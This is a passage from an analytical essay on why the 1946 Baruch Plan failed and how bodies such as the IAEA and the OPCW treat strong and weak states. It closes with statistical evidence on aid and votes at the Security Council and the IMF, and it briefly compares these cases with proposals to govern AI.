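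The report did not settle when the United States would stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues left the order of the steps to negotiation, because they thought the order might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. The order became one of the main disagreements between the American and Soviet governments.

### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

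President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of it. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan*, he kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left too little time for debate. He also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

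Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Each country would then have six months to pass its own laws against violations, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
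| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| How others learn of cheating | Any national mine or plant is a warning | The same, starting with a survey of uranium | A committee under the Security Council |
| Who punishes a violator | Other states, as they see fit | The UN, with no veto | Each state under its own laws, with the veto kept for UN action |
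| When American bombs go | At a stage to be negotiated | After control is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Both plans were obviously weak on enforcement. Under Gromyko's, a government that was secretly building a bomb would have had to prosecute itself. Baruch's removed the veto, but several American critics, including Acheson, thought this would achieve nothing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could take any action, including war, whatever the Security Council decided. TIME's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that UN delegates who had warmly applauded Baruch privately called the veto clause "unrealistic." But Truman publicly endorsed every provision, and Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto mattered that he had little room to compromise.

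The Soviet position changed a little in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Molotov asked to add permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

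At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could block it. Talks continued for more than two years without agreement. One idea was to set quotas for atomic production, but a November 1948 draft instruction for Soviet delegates described quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

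### The American monopoly during the transition

Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets while the United States still had its bombs. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet government had only two advantages in bargaining, which were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The plan required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the transition.

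The American government had its own reason to keep its bombs until late in the process. It had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union kept a large army in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, says the United States would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Gromyko's three-month deadline would have removed that deterrent before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Each government asked the other to rely on a promise that might later be broken, an unusually clear case of the commitment problem.

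American leaders also overestimated their advantage. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes Baruch as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium, and few people had enough information to contradict him. Secrecy also hid how weak the American arsenal was. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would have 196 bombs for a war against the Soviet Union. At the end of that year the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

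A more accurate forecast of when the Soviets would get the bomb would have given the Americans a reason to bargain harder for a deal, since a monopoly that will end in three years is worth much less than one that will last twenty. But it might also have tempted them to attack while they were still ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe think a more alarming estimate of Soviet progress would have made a preventive strike more likely, especially if the Americans had known where the targets were.

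### Soviet fear of inspection and of a Western majority

American planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets because they knew little about where Soviet facilities were. Baruch's survey would have supplied much of that information. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which inspection good enough to deter cheating also helps a rival to attack. Soviet fear of attack had some basis. Several American generals favoured using force to keep the bomb out of Soviet hands, and in 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow refused the Baruch Plan. Truman's government never adopted such a policy, but Stalin could not be sure that it never would. Foreign inspectors might also have weakened his hold on a closed society.

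Soviet officials expected the United States to dominate the Authority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, the adviser who had warned about the weak Soviet position on verification, wrote that any controlling organisation would in practice probably be American. The December vote suggests why, since the Soviet Union had only one ally among the Commission's twelve members. Without a veto, it would have had to accept punishments chosen by countries that mostly sided with the United States. The United States could expect to win such votes, so it risked much less by giving up the veto.

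### Spies, voters and senators

Spies gave the Soviet government much of what an exchange of information would have provided. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on details of the bomb's design. The Americans also published a great deal themselves. In August 1945 they released the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves, who was otherwise protective of secrets, had supported its publication.

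News of Soviet spying broke in February 1946, while the consultants were at work, and turned many Americans against cooperation. Historians disagree about how much the news changed government policy. Its effect is hard to isolate because it came at about the same time as a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran and the telegram from Moscow in which George Kennan argued that the Soviet Union was bound to expand.

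The American public had never consistently favoured sharing. In September 1945 about 70% of people opposed giving the secret of the bomb to other countries, although 90% thought those countries would soon have it anyway. In October only 17% supported control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs. Senators mattered even more, because a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had kept powerful senators out of his early negotiations, and they undermined him. Truman chose Baruch largely to avoid the same trouble, but the appointment that won support at home also made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. Stalin faced no comparable pressure, since he decided atomic policy largely by himself.

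### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the monopoly on which the American plan rested. The test surprised most American officials, although Bush and Conant's estimate of four years had been close. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. Together the two countries had more than 100 warheads in 1949 and more than 10,000 ten years later. The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had far weaker powers than either Baruch or the consultants had proposed.

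The test also removed one obstacle, because both sides now had bombs to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal conventional and nuclear power might have made a balanced bargain easier to reach in 1946. Later events only partly support this. The superpowers agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, once their arsenals were roughly equal, but they never came close to handing their bombs to an international authority.

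### Did either government mean its offer?

The American consultants seem to have believed that their plan could work. Most historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think Baruch's commitment was weak at best, and Shane Maddock mentions the possibility that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Truman was interested enough to let the proposal go forward, but he seems to have lost faith in it by the middle of 1946, at about the time the United States formally offered it, as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive.

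Historians mostly think the Soviet plan, which Gromyko presented, was propaganda and perhaps also a way to learn about the American programme. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. His recollection is late, but it fits Stalin's order for a crash programme in August 1945. Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, adds that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the UN talks. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so their care over the wording does not show that they wanted a treaty.

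Both countries kept working on atomic weapons during the talks, but this is weak evidence of bad faith, because a government that sincerely hoped for a deal would still want a bomb in case the talks failed. The terms each side refused to trade are better evidence. Baruch would not drop his demand to remove the veto over punishing violations, though Acheson and others thought the demand strategically worthless, and the Soviet government never accepted international ownership of its plants. Neither side seems to have tried very hard to find out what the other would settle for.

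### Could a different sequence have worked?

If the main obstacle was who had to go first, smaller steps might have helped. Suppose a state gains 1 if the plan is completed, but loses 3 if it makes its whole concession and its rival then backs out. It should go first only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to follow through. If the two sides instead exchange a tenth of their concessions at a time, a state loses at most 0.3 if its rival backs out, so a likelihood of about 23% is enough.

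The State Department's plan of December 1945 would have allowed a looser sequence, in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow. This angered Truman, who made him put them back.

A deal made in small steps was difficult because the most important concessions were hard to divide. The United States could have dismantled its bombs a few at a time, but the Soviet Union could not safely reveal even a few atomic sites if those sites could lead American planners to the rest. Neither side could take back what it had shared if the deal collapsed, whether that was the location of Soviet sites or American knowledge of how to build a bomb. Better sequencing could have reduced the risk to both sides, but probably not enough for Stalin to accept.

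An earlier approach might have had a better chance. Stalin ordered his crash programme only after Hiroshima, so an offer in 1944, when Bohr proposed one, would have reached him before he had committed himself. He already knew about the American project from his spies, so telling him about it openly could have shown some trust while giving away few secrets. This is speculation, though, and Stalin might well have taken the offer as a sign of weakness.

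### What the case shows about the three claims

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons. The most encouraging is that a frightening technology can turn a radical plan into official policy, as it did within a year of Hiroshima. They also find that some realists supported international control and that their support may have been crucial, but that they quickly dropped it. Such support could be shallow. Groves signed the letter recommending the Acheson–Lilienthal report, but two months earlier he had written that if the world was going to have atomic weapons, the United States must have the best and the most. Other lessons concern secrecy, public opinion, the influence of scientists and the confusion in policymaking.

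Their main conclusion is that several causes were each probably enough to make the plan fail. They think that better-informed and better-organised policymaking would not have saved it, and that success would have needed something like Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker for the Soviet Union than for the United States because they found much less historical work on the Soviet side. If they are right, the case is also less useful for testing any one explanation. For example, if mistrust over Europe was enough to defeat the plan, its failure does not show whether the fear of inspection would have done so alone.

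The consent claim gets the most support. The Soviet Union refused outright. The United States offered to give up both its best weapon and its veto on atomic matters, but the plan would have bound it only at the end of a process that it could stop at any stage, and the Senate never had to vote on it. The offer shows that a leading state may be willing to propose a binding authority on favourable terms, but not that it would accept one.

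The capture claim was never tested, because no one created the Authority that might have ruled against its founder. The case shows that the fear of capture can be enough to stop an institution from forming. Baruch's changes made that fear more reasonable by giving the side with the votes a power to punish that the consultants had left out.

The most telling evidence for the coercion claim is that the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not force the Soviet Union to accept control. Few states have had such an advantage over a rival in one kind of weapon. But the United States had a small number of bombs, the Soviet army was in Europe, and the American public was tired of war, so the advantage was smaller than it looks. The United States also did not try to impose the plan through penalties short of war, so the case provides little evidence about whether such penalties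 could have worked.

A single failure also cannot show whether the conditions were unusually good or bad. Some were very favourable. The two countries had just been allies, everyone had seen what the bomb did to a city, and all atomic weapons depended on one fairly rare metal. Others were terrible, above all that only one side had the weapon. Someone who stresses the favourable conditions will take the failure as strong evidence for realism, while someone who stresses the unfavourable ones will think a later attempt between more equal rivals could end differently.

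People who now campaign for a similar plan for AI face different conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead in AI, that the technology is already spread through the economy, and that its dangers are harder to see than those of a bomb. They add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. But they also wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their economic systems are less incompatible. The consultants' central idea is harder to apply to AI. Under their plan, a uranium mine outside the Authority's control would have been a warning in itself because it had no lawful purpose, but a large data centre has many ordinary uses.

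## How inspection bodies for nuclear and chemical weapons treat strong and weak states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is much weaker than the body American planners designed in 1946. Governments keep their own mines, plants and reactors, and the agency sends inspectors to check how they use them. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which began work in 1997, are the closest existing bodies to an international authority over a dangerous technology. Some proposals for controlling AI cite both as models, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Both bodies have dealt with great powers as well as weak states, so their records offer evidence of how much a state's strength affects its treatment.

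### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, exempts five states from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five are now also the permanent members of the Security Council. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline and provides no inspectors to check that they do. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* quotes Article III, which requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of checks.

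West Germany and Japan objected that inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their nuclear industries and might steal their secrets, while American firms would not be inspected. In 1967 President Johnson therefore offered to open American civilian plants to inspection as well, and the other four nuclear powers later made similar offers. None of the offers covers weapons. West Germany and Japan also won limits on where inspectors could go inside a plant. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but the treaty would have meant little if they had not joined, so they had more bargaining power over the rules than small states had.

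India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, exempted India from their rule against selling nuclear fuel and technology to countries that refuse full inspection. The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China.

All this fits the capture claim, but weaker states also gained, because a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American alliances and pressure also discouraged states from building one.

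### How inspectors check a declaration

A government first measures its nuclear material and sends the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an account of it, according to a tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit organisation. Inspectors then count items such as fuel rods, measure some of them and compare the results with the account and the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA also takes environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of undeclared work, and makes some inspections without warning.

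Inspectors calculate how much bulk material, such as powder or liquid, is missing by adding what arrived to the opening stock, then subtracting what left and the closing stock. Because of measurement error, the result is almost never exactly zero. Suppose a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and the error in its balance is 1%, or 8 kg. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. If inspectors accept false alarms 5% of the time, they have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it is at least about 26 kg, enough for three bombs. Accounting alone is therefore too weak for a large plant, and inspectors also have to rely on the seals and cameras.

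If inspectors find a breach, the case goes to the agency's board of 35 governments, which decides by majority vote, with no vetoes. The board can cut off technical help, but for anything stronger it has to report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five exempt powers can veto punishment.

The agency does most of its work without such disputes. Its director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year and checked over 1,400 sites, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

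### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the treaty at the start and passed the agency's inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, and some of the secret work took place in other buildings on the same site.

The agency uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. By 1998 the agency had destroyed the equipment and found no sign that Iraq could still make material for a bomb. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards should test whether a declaration is complete as well as correct (US Department of Energy, 2021). Since 1997 states have been able to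 sign an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Signing is voluntary, whereas Iraq had to accept inspections because it had just lost a war and was under an embargo.

In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, contrary to American claims. American search teams later confirmed that he was right. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, treat his stand as a notable sign of the agency's political independence, although they also credit American leadership with making the system work. In 2005 the United States opposed giving him a third term, but found little support and gave up. This counts against the capture claim, since the agency's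 strongest member could neither get the finding it wanted nor remove the director who refused it. But the finding did not stop the invasion, which began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in from 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's chemists found traces of several separations at different times, so the declaration was false. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider.

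The United States thought about bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994 but made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating early, but no one had a penalty both strong enough to stop it and safe to use. This does not fit a simple version of realism, in which stronger states would force a poor country with few friends to comply. North Korea's artillery could reach Seoul, and China did not want its government to collapse. After the 2006 nuclear test all five permanent members of the Security Council voted for sanctions, and they tightened them severely in 2016 and 2017, but North Korea kept building weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed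 the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. By then Russia was receiving North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine, according to a British ambassador quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). ABC Color's *Grossi insta a la comunidad internacional a reafirmar su compromiso* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grossi said the nuclear programme was still going ahead.

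### Iran: sanctions, a deal and two wars

Iran hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions. American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks did more damage than the Council's. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% wanted for a bomb, and to accept closer inspection. Sanctions helped change an important security policy without a war, but most of the pressure came from powerful states acting outside the institution.

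The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the veto, known as "snapback", which the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single member could bring the sanctions back over the others' objections.

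The threat of restored UN sanctions, known as snapback, put pressure on Iran to comply with the 2015 nuclear deal, but nothing in the deal could force the United States to do the same. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. From 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

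On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany then used the snapback procedure, which restored UN sanctions in September. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that neither side had formally ended by early December.

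These attacks damaged the inspection system. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, notes that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. The agency withdrew its staff for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. According to the text of an agency report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian, the two sides agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution against Iran.

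By November 2026 inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power station. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* recounts that the agency reported it could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235. That is more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb, though Iran would normally enrich the uranium further before making one.

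Iran also argues that inspection invites attack. Its envoy pointed out that the 2025 war began a day after the board's finding, and Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* adds that the 2026 war began a day after the agency reported new activity near the bombed sites. The timing does not show that either report caused a war, since attacks on this scale take much longer than a day to prepare. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Even if that is false, Iran has reason to fear that facts given to inspectors could help an attacker, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

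The IAEA's statute obliges its board to report a breach to the Security Council, but the board waited 15 months to give Iran time. The sponsors of the eventual resolution acknowledged this in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and for that reason the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered the Council unlikely to act. Eight days later the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions on Iran. They say the sanctions expired in October 2025, while Britain and the United States say every state must still obey them. The snapback procedure could restore the sanctions despite a veto, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them.

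The agency can do even less about the states that bombed the sites. Israel is outside the treaty, the United States is exempt from compulsory inspection, and an American veto protects both in the Security Council. In 1982, after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, the agency's members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out, withheld money and returned after the agency confirmed Israel's membership. Some Iranian politicians conclude that the treaty is useless to them. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman as saying that it "has brought us no benefit". The treaty lets any member leave at three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were debating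 that step in November 2026.

The agency's treatment of South Korea in 2004 is a closer comparison, because South Korea had also broken its safeguards agreement. Its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea, an American ally, to the Security Council. Iran complained of a double standard. But South Korea had disclosed the work itself, and the amount was far too small for a bomb. Those facts may have influenced the board more than the alliance did.

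### Chemical weapons: the same rules for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, exempts no class of states. Every member has to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, by far the largest stocks in the world. Russia finished destroying its stock in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Both countries let international inspectors work inside military sites for years, and the United States paid more than a billion dollars towards destroying Russia's weapons.

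The United States and Russia also missed the final deadline of 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. In 2011 the other members had voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let them continue the work under closer reporting requirements. Leniency made sense because both were making progress and a penalty would not have sped up the destruction.

Great powers found this treaty easier to accept because they had little use for chemical weapons. Troops with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter one. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, years before the treaty existed. Inspection gave each side confidence that the other was also disarming, but it did not make the United States give up a weapon it wanted to keep.

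The United States was more guarded about inspections it could not predict. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, and the organisation's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. But an American law of 1998 lets the president refuse such an inspection on grounds of national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

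American pressure was most visible in the case of José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who first led the OPCW. Members had re-elected him unanimously in 2000, a year before his term ended. He was trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while the American government was making its case for war. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and ill-judged initiatives and pressed for his removal. In April 2002 the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. The following year a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

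Bustani's removal is among the clearest evidence for the capture claim. He believed Iraq was the reason, but this is less clear because the United States had other complaints about him. ElBaradei kept his post three years later, when the Iraq war had damaged American credibility and he had been proved right, which suggests that American control had limits.

Russia has faced only mild consequences since it destroyed its declared chemical weapons. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The OPCW confirmed the nerve agent's identity, and Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's council. Syria, a much weaker state, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after 2013 under threat of American strikes. Inspectors later found that its forces had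 used chemical weapons again, and in 2021 OPCW members suspended its voting rights. But in 2017 Russia had used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans biological weapons for all its members, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

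Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators said that inspections would miss cheats, because a small laboratory can make a biological weapon and much of the equipment has ordinary uses. They also said that inspections would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Some independent experts shared the doubts about catching cheats. But that September, reporters revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects that inspectors might have asked about, including a model of a germ bomb.

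The United States accepted inspections for chemical weapons but rejected them for biological weapons only a few years later. The Clinton administration secured ratification of the chemical treaty in 1997, while George W. Bush's rejected the biological weapons protocol, so a change of president may explain part of the difference. The two technologies also differ in how easily they can be inspected. Inspectors can measure tonnes of nerve agent and watch workers burn it, but a dangerous microbe can grow from a few cells, so an inspector would need to see far more and would still learn less about whether a state was cheating.

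### Treaties that bound both superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted deeper inspection from each other than either accepted from the IAEA. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each country kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The Soviet government accepted this imbalance partly because the American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes.

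In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The two sides could argue in the treaty's joint commission, but nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of this kind.

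New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits. The United States responded by withholding data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

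Both treaties worked for years without any authority above the two states, as models of repeated games predict, but each ended once one side thought the benefits were gone.

### When great powers accepted inspection

| Treaty | Must great powers accept inspection? | Who can act against a great power that cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, some civilian plants are open voluntarily | The Security Council, with the veto |
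| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | A vote of members, but only the Security Council can order sanctions |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No, nobody does | The Security Council, with the veto |
| 1987 missile treaty and New START | Yes, by each other | The other side, by retaliating or leaving |

Great powers accepted inspection of their weapons when their main rival accepted the same, when inspectors could count what mattered without learning much else, and when they could survive cheating by the other side. The superpowers still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few hidden missiles could not have decided a war between them. They could also withdraw, with six months' notice under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and three months' notice under New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

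The Chemical Weapons Convention weakens the consent claim but does not refute it. Great powers agreed to binding inspection by an outside body in which they had no veto, but they no longer depended on chemical weapons and could leave easily. The bilateral nuclear treaties covered weapons that the superpowers did depend on, but under those treaties the superpowers inspected each other, and no outside body could give them orders.

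Evidence that powerful states control inspection bodies is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly favours the five nuclear powers it recognises, and José Bustani lost his job as head of the chemical weapons inspectorate under American pressure. But Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, kept his job after contradicting American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 war. Powerful states have controlled penalties more reliably than they have controlled inspectors' findings.

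The record supports the coercion claim more strongly, since no inspection body has forced a great power to give up a weapon it wanted. But this is partly because nobody has tried penalizing the United States, Russia or China on a scale comparable to the penalties on Iran. Weaker states have also sometimes avoided being forced to disarm, when a permanent member of the Security Council shielded them or when, like North Korea, they could do too much damage in retaliation.

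## What statistical studies show about institutions and state power

Anyone can pick cases to suit an argument about inspection bodies. José Bustani's dismissal supports the claim that powerful states capture these bodies, but Mohamed ElBaradei's survival in office counts against it. Statistical studies reduce this problem by using every country and year with usable data, although most of the data concern money and trade rather than weapons.

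### The price of a vote on the Security Council

Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve for two years and cannot run again immediately. This lets researchers compare a country's foreign aid while it holds a seat with its aid before and after. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) makes this comparison for developing countries from 1946 to 2001. American aid rose by 59% on average when a country joined the Council, or about $16 million for a typical member. The increase was almost 170% in the years when the New York Times covered the Council most, and essentially zero in years when it seldom mentioned the Council.

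The timing of the extra aid doesn't fit the explanation that other governments notice council members' needs, or that a country gaining influence wins both seats and aid. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, and it fell back soon after the country left the council, when its needs were as well known as before. Aid from UN agencies also rose by about 53% in the busiest years. This increase seems to have come mainly through UNICEF, the children's fund, which has always had an American head.

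The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The 59% figure is only weakly statistically significant, and the method exaggerates increases from zero. Kuziemko and Werker used logarithms of aid amounts. Zero has no logarithm, so they treated countries that received no aid as having received one dollar. A country that went from nothing to a million dollars counted as a millionfold increase. When they left out the cases with no aid, the increase in the busiest years fell to about 40%, but that estimate misses any country that got aid only because it had a seat.

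Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, found a similar pattern at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency and sets conditions on their policies. In data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, temporary Council members were more likely to take part in an IMF programme, and there was some evidence that they faced fewer conditions. In a 2015 article on loans from 1992 to 2008, the same researchers estimated that temporary members faced about 30% fewer conditions.

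None of this proves that money changed a vote, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it. Dreher, Lang and colleagues come closer to proof in *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which uses Council members' voting records from 1946 to 2015. They argue that the United States rewards governments openly when American voters approve of them, and through international lenders when voters do not.

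Judged by the voting rules alone, a rotating seat on the Security Council is hardly worth buying. One index of voting power, which measures how often a member's vote would turn a losing side into a winning one, gives each permanent member 19.6% of the Council's power and each rotating member less than 0.2%. But a resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need four votes from rotating members.

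The payments support the capture claim, because a powerful state seems to be buying influence over an institution. They also support Keohane and Martin's reply to Mearsheimer that governments would hardly spend money on institutions that made no difference.

### Informal control of the IMF

The United States holds about 17% of the votes in the IMF. That is enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%, but far too little to approve a loan alone. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, argues that the United States' real influence is informal. Other members let it step in when something it cares about is at stake, and in return it accepts rules that give them more say the rest of the time.

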